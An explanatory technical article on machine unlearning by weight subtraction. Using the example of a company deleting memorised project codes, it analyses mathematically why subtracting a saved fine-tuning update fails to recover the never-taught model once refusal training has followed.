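# Why subtracting a fine-tuned memory can fail after later safety training

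## How a memory is trained into a model and subtracted again

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Training changes these numbers. The difference between the weights before and after a piece of training contains every change that training made, so subtracting that difference is an obvious way to try to undo the training. Researchers have removed behaviours and facts from models this way since 2022, because it takes almost no computation and no further training. The method can fail when the model has been trained further in the meantime.

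Suppose a company trains a model on the confidential codes of its projects so that staff can ask for them, and later trains the same model to refuse questions about those projects. The owner of the codes then asks the company to delete them. To remove the codes but keep the refusals, the company subtracts the saved weight changes from the first round of training from the current weights. This generally does not produce the model the company would have had if it had never taught the codes, because the refusal training started from a model already trained on them, and the changes it made depended on that starting point. Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, set up this situation as an experiment, with 64 random codes of the form AAA-1234-AAA-1234, each tied to a project identifier, followed by refusal training on the same projects.

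### Terms and the order of training

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The goal is to lower the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the dataset's text a low probability. A training run consists of many small steps. Each step computes the gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and moves the weight slightly in the opposite direction. The usual method for choosing the steps is AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients and their squares, and also shrinks every weight slightly each time. Safety training here means fine-tuning on prompts that the model should refuse.

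Many fine-tuning runs freeze the original weight matrices. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the trainer adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a frozen matrix and trains only the two thin ones. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million.

Write θ for the full list of trainable numbers (in a LoRA run, the adapter's numbers only). The company's model then passes through three states:

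θ_A → θ_AM → θ_AMS

θ_A is the model with its ordinary skills, θ_AM the same model after the memory stage, and θ_AMS the model after safety training as well. The model that received the same safety training but never the codes is θ_AS, the never-taught model. It exists only if somebody goes back to θ_A and trains it.

The memory update is the change that the memory stage made:

Δ_M = θ_AM − θ_A

Plain subtraction takes some multiple of it, λ, away from the final weights and gives θ_AMS − λΔ_M. If the company had asked for the deletion before any safety training, the outcome would follow from the definition alone:

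θ_AM − λΔ_M = θ_A + (1 − λ)Δ_M

At λ = 1 the last term vanishes and the result is θ_A, apart from rounding. At λ = 0.75 a quarter of the update stays in the model, and at λ = 1.25 the edit subtracts a quarter more than the update. These results don't depend on how the network stores facts, which optimizer the company used or how long it trained. Subtraction is of little practical use here, because the company already has θ_A on disk. It is worth doing only when the model has since learned something the company wants to keep, and then the identity above no longer applies.

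### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference between fine-tuned and original weights its usual name, the task vector. To make a model forget, they fine-tuned a copy of it on the very behaviour they wanted to remove, computed the task vector τ, and subtracted a multiple of τ from the original model:

θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

Here θ_pre is the model before fine-tuning, so the edit pushes the original model away from the behaviour rather than returning a fine-tuned model to its earlier state. In terms of the fine-tuned weights, the result is θ_ft − (1 + λ)τ, so any positive λ subtracts more than fine-tuning added. They chose λ by trial on held-out data. For image models, they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and used the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the model's accuracy on a control task.

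One set of experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions. The eight target tasks included recognising car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and the control was ImageNet, a general photo collection. In another set, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting vector, and counted the toxic texts among a thousand that the edited model produced. The control was perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next. The table gives the results for the largest model of each kind.

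| Edit | Accuracy on target tasks (CLIP ViT-L/14) | Accuracy on control task | Toxic texts (GPT-2 Large) | Perplexity on control text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Training to raise the loss | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The most informative comparison is with a random vector of the same size as the task vector. On the image tasks, it lowered control accuracy as much as the task vector did, but it lowered target accuracy by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The drop in target accuracy therefore depended on the direction of the edit, not just its size. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the target, removed the behaviour but also most of the model's competence.

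The effect was uneven. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but accuracy on everyday scenes fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. The edited version of GPT-2 Small wrote 25 toxic texts per thousand and the randomly perturbed version wrote 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

None of these experiments included a later training stage between learning and subtraction. Ilharco and colleagues measured τ starting from θ_pre and applied it to θ_pre. They also had no never-taught model to use as a target, because CLIP had learned about traffic signs in its original training. Their purpose was to make it worse at recognising them. The 2022 results show that a task vector can weaken a chosen behaviour with a modest loss of other abilities, but the experiments did not test subtraction after the model had been trained further.

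*SoK* (2025), a later survey of methods for removing knowledge from language models, also subtracts the vector from the pre-trained weights. It describes the method as theoretically effective when the task to be removed is irrelevant to the retained tasks or contradicts them. Refusal training about the projects whose codes the model holds is relevant to those codes, and the formula has no term for later training. Task vectors were still in use in November 2026, when *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reported that they do less damage than gradient ascent in a single removal but that the damage accumulates over repeated removals.

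The company trained the project codes into the model in a separate stage, so it can compute Δ_M from its saved files. Most people who want to delete something from a model can't do this. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) points out that earlier work on removal by subtraction assumes a separate vector for the unwanted material is available. When a model has learned wanted and unwanted material together, someone must first construct that vector.

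### What counts as a successful removal

The owner of the codes cares most that nobody can extract them from the model. Checking that the model no longer recites them is a weak test, because it may decline to state a code yet still give it a higher probability than other strings. Sweeney therefore compares the probability of each true code with those of 31 decoys. The score, called the secret AUC, is 1 when the true code always ranks first and 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance. A score of 0.1 is worse for the owner than 0.5, because an attacker who notices that true codes rank near the bottom can reverse the ranking. The calibrated score is therefore the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

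The company also wants the rest of the model's behaviour to survive, which here means its ordinary skills and its refusals. Sweeney measures the refusals by a margin:

m(θ) = log p(refusal) − log p(compliant answer), on the same prompt

Refusal closure then places the edited model on a scale between the unedited final model and the never-taught one:

closure = [m(edited) − m(θ_AMS)] / [m(θ_AS) − m(θ_AMS)]

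For example, if the final model has a margin of 4 and the never-taught model has a margin of 10, an edit that raises the final model's margin to 7 has a closure of 0.5. An edit that makes the model less likely to refuse has a negative closure.

A stricter standard requires removal to produce the never-taught model itself. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only to methods that aim at this. Because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, their exact definition requires the removal procedure to produce the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the same criterion and add that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not satisfy it. Sweeney removes chance from the comparison by training θ_AS with the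 same safety data, data order and random seed, so there is a single set of weights to aim for.

A model that exactly matches θ_AS cannot reveal the codes, because θ_AS was never trained on them. But a model that doesn't reveal the codes may still differ from θ_AS. For example, a model that refuses every question passes any test that only checks its output for the right answer, while a retrained model, as Yoon and colleagues note, may well give partly correct answers to the same questions. Having weights close to θ_AS doesn't guarantee that the codes are gone either. The memory update may be small compared with the weights as a whole, so θ_AMS can be close to θ_AS and still contain every code.

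Plain negation has produced mixed results of this kind on language models. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained one copy of a model on all the authors and another on only those to be forgotten, then subtracted the second copy's task vector from the first copy. For comparison, they trained a reference model on only the remaining authors.

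With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, a score for how much of the forgotten authors' text the model could reproduce fell from 0.726 to 0.059, almost exactly the reference model's 0.064. For the authors it should have kept, the same score fell from 0.737 to 0.207, while the reference model scored 0.748. The two models' answers on the forgotten authors also differed in a statistical comparison. Here, too, the subtraction came straight after the learning, so later training cannot explain the damage. Cai and colleagues attribute it to weights that the forgotten and retained authors share.

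### Personal memories in weights

Assistants that remember their users mostly store those memories externally and look them up when needed. In 2026, several groups worked on writing them into the model's weights instead. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) store facts about a user in a LoRA adapter attached to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, then gradually shrink the adapter columns that hold each fact as simulated days pass. When asked about expired facts, the model correctly answered 59% of the time that it did not know, while models trained on a stream of facts by three conventional methods never did. It recalled 68% of the facts that were still valid, compared with 82% for the best conventional method.

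Fading on a schedule is different from deletion on request. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh note that external stores have operations for adding, updating and deleting entries, while model parameters do not. Facts in their method also share columns, so when a new fact is written to a column that an older one uses, the new fact's decay rate replaces the old one's. In *User as Engram* (2026), a LoRA edit that holds one user's facts takes part in every computation the model performs, so it also affects text unrelated to that user.

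Two surveys find that deletion is the weak point of such systems. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate memory held inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion among the kinds they compare. In *Always-On Agents*, a review of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) write that memory in weights has no "tombstone", the marker a database uses to record that an entry has been deleted. They say a proper delete would trace a behaviour to the update that produced it and revert that update without replaying the whole training history. They found no work on weight memory in their collection that offers this. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping each user's adapter separate from the shared weights, as *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes, so that deleting the memory means deleting a file.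 This works only if the memory never enters the weights from which later training starts.

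## Why later training changes what has to be subtracted

The company obtained its safety update by training a model that already held the codes. Write that update as Δ_S(AM) = θ_AMS − θ_AM, and write Δ_S(A) = θ_AS − θ_A for the update that the same training would have made to a model without the codes. Adding up the stages gives

θ_AMS = θ_A + Δ_M + Δ_S(AM)

θ_AS = θ_A + Δ_S(A)

Taking Δ_M and the second line away from the first leaves

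θ_AMS − Δ_M − θ_AS = Δ_S(AM) − Δ_S(A)

The left side is the error of plain subtraction at λ = 1, which is the gap between the edited model and the never-taught model. The right side is the difference between the two safety updates. The equation holds exactly for any network and optimizer. This subtraction is therefore exact only if safety training changes every weight by the same amount whether or not the model holds the codes. For any other λ, the error also contains (1 − λ)Δ_M, so the edit is exact only if the two safety updates happen to differ by (λ − 1)Δ_M.

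There is little reason to expect later safety training to change a model's weights in the same way with and without the memory, because training computes each gradient at the current weights. Given a refusal prompt about one of the projects, a model that holds the project's code may assign the code a far higher probability than a model that doesn't, which gives the two models different losses and gradients. After one step, their weights have moved by different amounts, so the difference between the models has changed, and training computes the next gradients at these new weights.

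The company cannot use the identity to predict the size of the error, because the identity contains θ_AS, which the company doesn't have. *Unrolling SGD* (2021), an earlier study of approximate unlearning, likewise could not use the distance to a perfectly unlearned model to design a removal method, because computing that distance requires the perfectly unlearned model. It used a Taylor series instead, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. Sweeney's analysis of the project-code experiment applies a Taylor series to an entire safety run.

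### A safety run as a function of its starting weights

As in Sweeney's experiment, fix the safety data, their order, the random seed and the optimizer settings. The final weights then depend only on the starting weights, so the run is a function T, the training map. With u as a shorter name for the memory update Δ_M,

θ_AS = T(θ_A) and θ_AMS = T(θ_A + u)

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) study training in this form in *The Butterfly Effect* by copying a network, changing the copy's weights slightly, training both with identical randomness and measuring how far apart they end up. Fixing the randomness can be done in practice. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of small GPT-2 models on data that differed in one row of one batch, and confirmed that the weights within each pair were identical to the last bit until the step with the changed row.

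When u is small, the effect of starting at θ_A + u instead of θ_A is nearly proportional to u:

θ_AMS = θ_AS + DT(θ_A)u + ρ

DT(θ_A) is the derivative of the training map, a matrix with one row and one column for every trainable weight. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the final value of weight i changes with the starting value of weight j. For the rank-8 adapter described earlier, which has 65,536 weights on a single matrix, DT would have more than four billion entries. The derivation needs only the product of DT and u, which a few extra training runs can estimate. The remainder ρ contains everything that is not proportional to u.

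That product is the carried direction p, what the memory update has become by the end of safety training. The carried difference r is the change it has undergone:

p = DT(θ_A)u, r = p − u

Substituting these into the error of plain subtraction gives

θ_AMS − λu − θ_AS = (1 − λ)u + r + ρ

At λ = 1, only r + ρ remains. By the exact identity, this is also the difference between the two safety updates, so r is a first-order estimate of how much the memory altered the effect of safety training. Subtracting u assumes that r is zero, meaning that DT leaves u unchanged. Tuning λ relaxes this assumption slightly, since the edit is then accurate to first order if DT changes the length of u but not its direction, and λ is set to the factor by which the length changes.

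### What no choice of λ can remove

Safety training will usually turn u as well as rescale it. Split r into a part that lies along u and a part r⊥ perpendicular to u. For every λ,

‖θ_AMS − λu − θ_AS‖ ≥ ‖r⊥‖ − (L₂/2)‖u‖²

where the double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. The proof takes three lines. Project the error (1 − λ)u + r + ρ onto the directions perpendicular to u. The term (1 − λ)u disappears, r becomes r⊥, and ρ becomes a vector no longer than ρ itself. Since projecting a vector never lengthens it, the full error is at least as long as this projection, which is at least ‖r⊥‖ − ‖ρ‖ long. Taylor's theorem supplies the last piece, ‖ρ‖ ≤ (L₂/2)‖u‖².

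L₂ limits how fast DT can change as the starting weights move away from θ_A, and therefore how far DT can drift from its value at θ_A over a given distance. If DT were the same everywhere, L₂ would be zero and the first-order account would be exact. L₂ exists only if T is twice differentiable between θ_A and θ_A + u, which requires smooth losses and an optimizer without sudden switches along the way. AdamW meets this requirement only under extra conditions on its running averages.

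The bound is useful only when its right side is positive. If u keeps its direction but its length halves, r⊥ also halves, while the remainder term falls to a quarter. If r⊥ is 0.3 times as long as u, for example, the bound is positive whenever ‖u‖ is below 0.6/L₂. So for a small enough memory update, any turning at all makes plain subtraction miss the never-taught weights at every value of λ. For a large update, the theorem may guarantee nothing, and only an experiment can measure the error. Sweeney proves the inequality but reports no value of L₂ for a language model.

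### An example with two weights

A model with two weights, x and y, shows each of these quantities at work. Let the safety loss be

L(x, y) = ¼(x + y − 2)²

so that the loss is zero wherever x + y = 2. Its gradient is ½(x + y − 2) in each coordinate. Safety training takes two steps of plain gradient descent with step size 0.5, and each step therefore adds ¼(2 − x − y) to both weights. The model starts at θ_A = (0, 0), and the memory update is u = (1, 0).

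Without the memory, x + y starts at 0. The first step adds 0.5 to each weight and reaches (0.5, 0.5). The sum is now 1, so the second step adds 0.25 to each weight and reaches θ_AS = (0.75, 0.75), where the safety loss is 0.0625.

With the memory, safety training starts from (1, 0), where the sum of the weights is already 1. The first step adds 0.25 to each weight and the second adds 0.125, giving θ_AMS = (1.375, 0.375). The safety update is (0.375, 0.375), half the never-taught model's (0.75, 0.75), because the memory had already moved the model halfway to the safety target.

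Plain subtraction at λ = 1 now removes the whole memory update, including its contribution to the safety target, without replacing that contribution. The result is (0.375, 0.375), with a safety loss of 0.391, about six times that of the never-taught model. The carried direction is p = θ_AMS − θ_AS = (0.625, −0.375), which has a nonzero y component even though the memory stage never changed y. The carried difference is r = (−0.375, −0.375), which equals the safety update with the memory minus the safety update without it.

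The table compares several edits, and its last column repeats the comparison with the safety target moved to x + y = −2. Moving the target changes the loss to ¼(x + y + 2)² but does not change p or any of the distances.

| Vector subtracted | Weights, target 2 | Distance from never-taught model | Safety loss, target 2 | Safety loss, target −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.375, 0.375) | 0.729 | 0.016 | 0.141 |
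| 0.25u | (1.125, 0.375) | 0.530 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.625u | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.004 |
| u | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.530 | 0.391 | 0.016 |
| p | (0.75, 0.75) | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

Plain subtraction brings the weights closest to the never-taught model at λ = 0.625. The remaining distance, 0.375, is the length of r⊥ = (0, −0.375). Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is a linear operation, so L₂ is zero here, the lower bound equals the error, and subtracting p recovers θ_AS exactly. In a real network, subtracting p would leave the remainder ρ.

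At λ = 0.25, the edited model has the same safety loss as the never-taught model to the last digit, but three quarters of the memory update is still in its weights. A company that chose λ only by checking that the model's refusals matched the expected level could settle on this value.

More safety training doesn't fix the problem. Each step halves the remaining distance between x + y and the target, so the never-taught model's loss approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The model edited at λ = 1 also improves with a longer safety run, but its loss never falls below 0.25.

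With the target at −2, the memory moves the model away from the target, so safety training has to change each weight by −1.125, compared with −0.75 for the never-taught model. Subtracting the memory leaves this extra change in place, and the edited model ends with a safety loss of 0.016, lower than that of either the unedited or the never-taught model. Its weights are still as far from the never-taught model's as they were with the target at 2. The slope of the safety loss at θ_AS explains why the effect on the loss changes sign: r lowers both weights by 0.375, which moves them away from a target of 2 but towards a target of −2. Errors of the same length can therefore leave refusals either weaker or stronger than they should be.

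### When the memory update passes through unchanged

In the same example, subtraction can be exact for other choices of u. If u = (1, −1), the memory doesn't change x + y, so safety training takes the same steps it would have taken without the memory, and subtracting u is exact after any number of steps. If u = (1, 1), two steps shrink it to a quarter of its length without changing its direction, so λ = 0.25 is exact. Subtraction fails at every λ for u = (1, 0) because that vector is a mixture of these two directions, and safety training shrinks only the part along (1, 1).

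What decides the matter is curvature, the rate at which the gradient of the safety loss changes as the weights move. For one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, T(θ) = θ − ηg(θ), where g is the safety gradient. Differentiating gives DT = I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. Hence

r = −ηHu

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) derives this term for any two tasks trained one after the other, with one step each. The later task's update shifts by the learning rate times that task's curvature times the earlier update. This shift is zero when moving along u leaves the later task's gradient unchanged.

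The step-by-step formula has a counterpart for training that runs to completion, in a linear regression model that Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, analyse. Each stage fits its own dataset but pays a penalty of strength μ for moving away from the previous stage's weights. The final weights after the later stage, with inputs X and targets y, are

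T(θ) = (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + μθ)

Differentiating this gives DT = μ(XᵀX + μI)⁻¹, regardless of where training started. Along a direction where XᵀX has eigenvalue s, later training multiplies the earlier update by μ/(s + μ). The update is unchanged if no later example involves that direction (s = 0), and a quarter of it remains if s = 3μ. Plain subtraction at λ = 1 is therefore exact only if the later data do not involve u, that is, if Xu = 0.

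Yu and colleagues use this model to prove a limit on a different kind of removal. They train two models on the same stages in opposite orders, then make both forget a dataset by gradient ascent. Each step of ascent enlarges the difference between the models, and their predictions diverge exponentially, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. They also observed this kind of divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The theorem covers methods that use only gradients on the data to be forgotten. It does not cover plain subtraction, which uses a saved update, but that update has a similar defect, because the company saved Δ_M before safety training and would subtract the same vector whatever training came next.

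In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) computed all of DT for a small network with 4,810 weights that classifies handwritten digits. Changes to the starting weights along about 3,000 directions came through training almost unchanged in size and direction. Training magnified changes along about 500 directions, some by orders of magnitude, and shrank them along about 750. Magnification cannot occur in the two-weight example because its loss is a simple bowl.

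A memory update that lay wholly among the 3,000 neutral directions would survive safety training intact, so plain subtraction could still remove it. Moving the weights along these directions had almost no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary digit images, but it did affect predictions for images unlike the training data, such as white noise or digits with inverted colours. By analogy, subtraction should work well for a memory that appears only on prompts quite unlike the safety prompts. The project codes are a harder case because the refusal prompts name the same projects. An update that makes the model recite the codes probably also changes how it responds to those prompts, so safety training will act on it.

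### How long the approximation holds

In one small network, how small u had to be for the first-order prediction to hold depended on its direction. Belrose and Scherlis perturbed the network's starting weights by increasing amounts and retrained it. Along one of the neutral directions, the outcome followed the prediction for perturbations up to a length of 1,000. Along the direction that training magnified most, the prediction failed at a length between 0.1 and 1. L₂ is a single worst-case number for all directions, so the bound may understate the error for many memory updates.

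The length of the safety run matters too. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) ask what a model would have been like without one stage of its training, which is the company's question in general form. They estimate how the stage's effect carries through the later steps, using a first-order approximation, and prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the square of the initial difference, like the remainder above, and exponentially with the number of training steps that follow. The error in real training may be well below this bound. In the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues tracked, the distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially.

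Zhang and colleagues also checked their estimates by retraining without the stage, running the later stages from the checkpoint before it. In runs with three stages, they compared the estimated and true effects on the model's log-probabilities over a set of test examples. For a Gemma-3 language model learning to detect toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages. On photographs of faces, they rose from 0.55 for the earliest stage to 0.84 for the last, as the error limit would suggest, but on chest X-rays the last stage had the lowest correlation, 0.74. First-order propagation thus captures much of how omitting a stage changes behaviour. However, correlation doesn't test whether the estimated effect is the right size, because estimates that were always half the true value would still have a correlation of 1. These runs also didn't use AdamW.

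The one-step formula for r loses accuracy faster. Sweeney's work on task order used it to predict which of two training orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. For instruction tuning, its predictions were 98.1% accurate with one step per task and 73.1% accurate with twenty, compared with 50% for guessing. In a larger set of trials on a Llama model, accuracy was 65.3% at fifty steps. These predictions rely on gradients and curvature near the starting point, while DT follows the curvature along the entire run. The decline is therefore a reason to compute p from the whole safety run rather than its first step.

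Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, where changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make two runs reach different solutions. But larger and earlier perturbations still made fine-tuning runs diverge, and a memory update present from the first step of safety training is the earliest possible perturbation. More pre-training did not always improve stability, as the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training was the least stable on two of five language tasks.

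### Distance in weights and difference in behaviour

Speck and Shepard provide an extreme case of later training transforming a small early difference. They trained pairs of 124-million-parameter models from scratch, changing one row at step 200 of 9,536. In one version, the row contained a passage about an invented person. The weights of the two models in a pair were 1.38 apart on average at step 249 and 236.9 apart at the end, about 170 times as far. Subtracting the difference saved at step 249 from the final model could close at most 0.6% of that final distance.

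At step 249, models that had read the passage predicted it measurably better than models that had read a different one in its place, in all eight pairs. By the last step, the advantage was too small to detect. Rows with a different passage or random characters moved the weights nearly as far, so the final distance depended little on what the model had read. The final distance between paired models was 44% of the distance between models trained from different random seeds, but blending the paired models' weights raised the loss only 3% as much as blending the weights of models from different seeds. This experiment tested pre-training near its most sensitive point, and a fine-tuned memory that the company trained in deliberately is unlikely to fade as a single passage does. Still, Kwok and colleagues found a similar mismatch in fine-tuned language models, where the distance between two models'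 weights had little or no correlation with their results on the same blending test.

The lower bound on plain subtraction concerns this kind of distance, which matters to a company partly because of the error's direction. In the one-step formula, r is the safety loss's curvature matrix applied to u, so it contains only directions along which the safety gradient changes. In the two-weight example, r points along x + y, the only quantity the safety loss depends on. An arbitrary displacement in a model with millions of weights may well leave refusals unchanged. The part of the error that comes from r is much less likely to, because safety training produced it.

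## How the optimizer and shared weights carry the update along

One step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference between two runs by I − ηH. A safety run of K steps applies K such factors in turn, so the derivative of the training map is their product:

DT = (I − η_K H_K) ⋯ (I − η₂H₂)(I − η₁H₁)

The rightmost factor acts first. H_t is the curvature of the loss on the step-t batch, evaluated at the weights the never-taught run has reached by that step. What happens to the memory update u depends on how these matrices act on it.

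### Curvature under gradient descent

If H_t u = 0 at every step, each factor leaves u unchanged, so p = u and plain subtraction is accurate to first order. The subtraction is exact if the two runs also have identical safety gradients at every step.

If u is an eigenvector of every H_t, curvature multiplies it by a number h_t without turning it, and the whole run only rescales it:

p = (1 − η_K h_K) ⋯ (1 − η₁h₁)u

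Setting λ to the product in front of u makes the subtraction work again. With a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a constant h of 10, each step removes a thousandth of what remains of u, so 37% is left after 1,000 steps. If h is −10 instead, which can occur where the loss surface curves downward, 1,000 steps make u 2.7 times as long.

In general, u mixes directions with different curvature, so it turns as training continues. Suppose it has two perpendicular parts of equal length, one with no curvature and one with h = 10. After the same 1,000 steps, the flat part is unchanged and the curved part has shrunk to 37% of its length, so the vector has turned by about 25 degrees. Removing the flat part requires λ = 1 and removing the curved part requires λ = 0.37, so no single λ removes both. The curvature also differs from batch to batch and changes as the weights move, so an update that starts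 as an eigenvector may not remain one.

Belrose and Scherlis computed DT for a small digit classifier and found that the directions training magnified also turned, each by less than about 53 degrees. The network could barely learn when confined to the neutral directions, but it learned about as well as in ordinary training when confined to the remaining ones. So in this network, training altered earlier differences mainly along the directions it needed for learning.

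### Why refusal training probably acts on the memory

The following argument is reasoning, and no measurement of a language model's DT supports it yet. A language model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If moving the weights by u changes the logits by Δz, the main part of the curvature along u is approximately

uᵀHu ≈ average over the safety text of Var(Δz)

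where the variance weights each token by the probability the model gives it. This approximation omits a term that is small when the model already fits the text well. The variance is zero only if u leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, and in that case this part of the curvature does not act on u at all. Because the refusal prompts name the same projects as the codes, u will almost certainly change the predicted probabilities at the point where the refusal should begin.

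Replacing the refusals with some other answer might not reduce the overlap much. Belrose and Scherlis found largely the same neutral directions when they retrained their classifier with shuffled labels, but almost none of them remained when they replaced the digit images with white noise. The inputs determined which directions training left alone, and the labels had little effect. If the same holds for language models, the overlap depends mostly on which prompts are used.

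The derivative can also understate the overlap. Before the memory stage, the model might give the first token of a code a probability of 0.00001. A small step along u hardly changes that probability, so the token contributes almost nothing to the variance. But if the full step raises the token's logit by 15, the probability rises to 0.97 and the safety gradient changes greatly. This effect is part of the remainder ρ, so a company would miss it even if it computed r perfectly.

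### Weight decay and clipping

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηκ at each step, where κ is the decay rate. It multiplies the difference between two runs by the same factor, so it shrinks u without turning it. With η = 10⁻⁴, κ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the total factor is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

At this rate, halving u would take about 690,000 steps, so weight decay explains almost none of the error in an ordinary fine-tuning run. In a LoRA run, weight decay shrinks both thin matrices, so their product shrinks to 0.998 of its original size.

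AdamW shrinks the weights uniformly because it applies weight decay directly to them. If a trainer added the decay to the gradient instead, the optimizer would divide it by a different number for each weight, and the shrinkage would no longer be uniform.

Many trainers also clip gradients, which means scaling down any gradient longer than a limit C to exactly that length. In the formulas that Sweeney derives for this case, clipping replaces H with

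(C/‖g‖)(I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²)H

The first factor weakens the effect of curvature. If the gradient is five times the clipping limit, a fifth of that effect remains. The bracket removes any difference that lies along the gradient itself, because two gradients that differ only in length become identical after clipping. Every gradient in the two-weight example points along (1, 1), so the two runs take identical steps and u does not change, as long as both runs are clipped and on the same side of the target. In a larger model, clipping may remove only part of the gradient difference and so change how u turns.

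### AdamW

Write m and v for AdamW's running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square. With gradient g, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηκ)θ − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

All products and divisions apply to each weight separately. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸.

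A difference in the weights now has two more places to go. Write a, b and c for the small differences between the two runs in θ, m and v. At the start of safety training, a = u and b = c = 0. Without clipping, Sweeney's recursion then updates them at each step:

h = Ha

b ← β₁b + (1 − β₁)h

c ← β₂c + 2(1 − β₂)gh

a ← (1 − ηκ)a − η[b̂/d − m̂ĉ/(2√v̂ d²)], where d = √v̂ + ε

After the last step, a is the carried direction p. Curvature turns the difference in weights into a difference in gradients, h. This difference enters both averages, which then change the weights. The first term in the square bracket is the change in the average gradient, scaled for each weight, and the second is the change in that scale. The second term usually opposes the first, because a larger gradient also raises v, which shortens the step.

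At the first step the two terms nearly cancel. Both averages then contain only the current gradient, so m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, and the bracket reduces to

hε/(|g| + ε)²

For a gradient of 0.001, this is about a hundred-thousandth of the first term. Each weight moves by almost exactly η whatever the size of its gradient, so both runs take the same step, which leaves u unchanged.

Later steps depend on how consistent the gradients are. Suppose a weight's gradient fluctuates from batch to batch around a steady mean ḡ, and the memory shifts it by a constant h. Once the averages have settled, the bracket is approximately

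(h/√v̂)(1 − R²), where R = ḡ/√v̂

R is near 1 or −1 when the gradients nearly agree and near 0 when they mostly cancel. At R = 0.9, only 19% of the first term remains, so the weight takes nearly the same steps in both runs and largely keeps its part of u. At R = 0.1, 99% remains, and AdamW acts on the difference like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/√v̂ for that weight. A large model contains weights of both kinds, so AdamW can shrink different coordinates of u by different fractions. It can therefore change the direction of u even when u is an eigenvector of H, which gradient descent would only rescale.

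Belrose and Scherlis also computed how much training stretches or shrinks weight differences in a larger image classifier, which has 61,706 weights. They trained it with Adam, which is AdamW without the separate weight decay. Most of the stretching factors were very close to one, as they had been under gradient descent with momentum. The calculation took hundreds of CPU-days and gave only these factors, not the directions in which the differences ended up. A vector can turn without changing length, so the result does not show that plain subtraction would work in that network.

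### Steps of fixed size

As Sweeney points out, AdamW still differs from gradient descent when β₁ and β₂ are zero. It divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves little except the sign. In the two-weight example, the safety target is still x + y = 2 and the memory update is still u = (1, 0), but each weight now moves by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the loss, or stays put when its gradient is zero.

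| Step | Without the memory | With the memory | Difference | Error of plain subtraction (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (1.25, 0.25) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.354 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.707 |

With fixed-size steps, the runs still differ by exactly u after two steps, whereas two steps of gradient descent changed the difference to (0.625, −0.375). The run with the memory reaches the target at step 2 and stops. The other run continues, so the difference changes direction and ends at (0.5, −0.5), the same limit that gradient descent approaches. Fixed-size steps therefore delay the failure in this example but don't change the final error.

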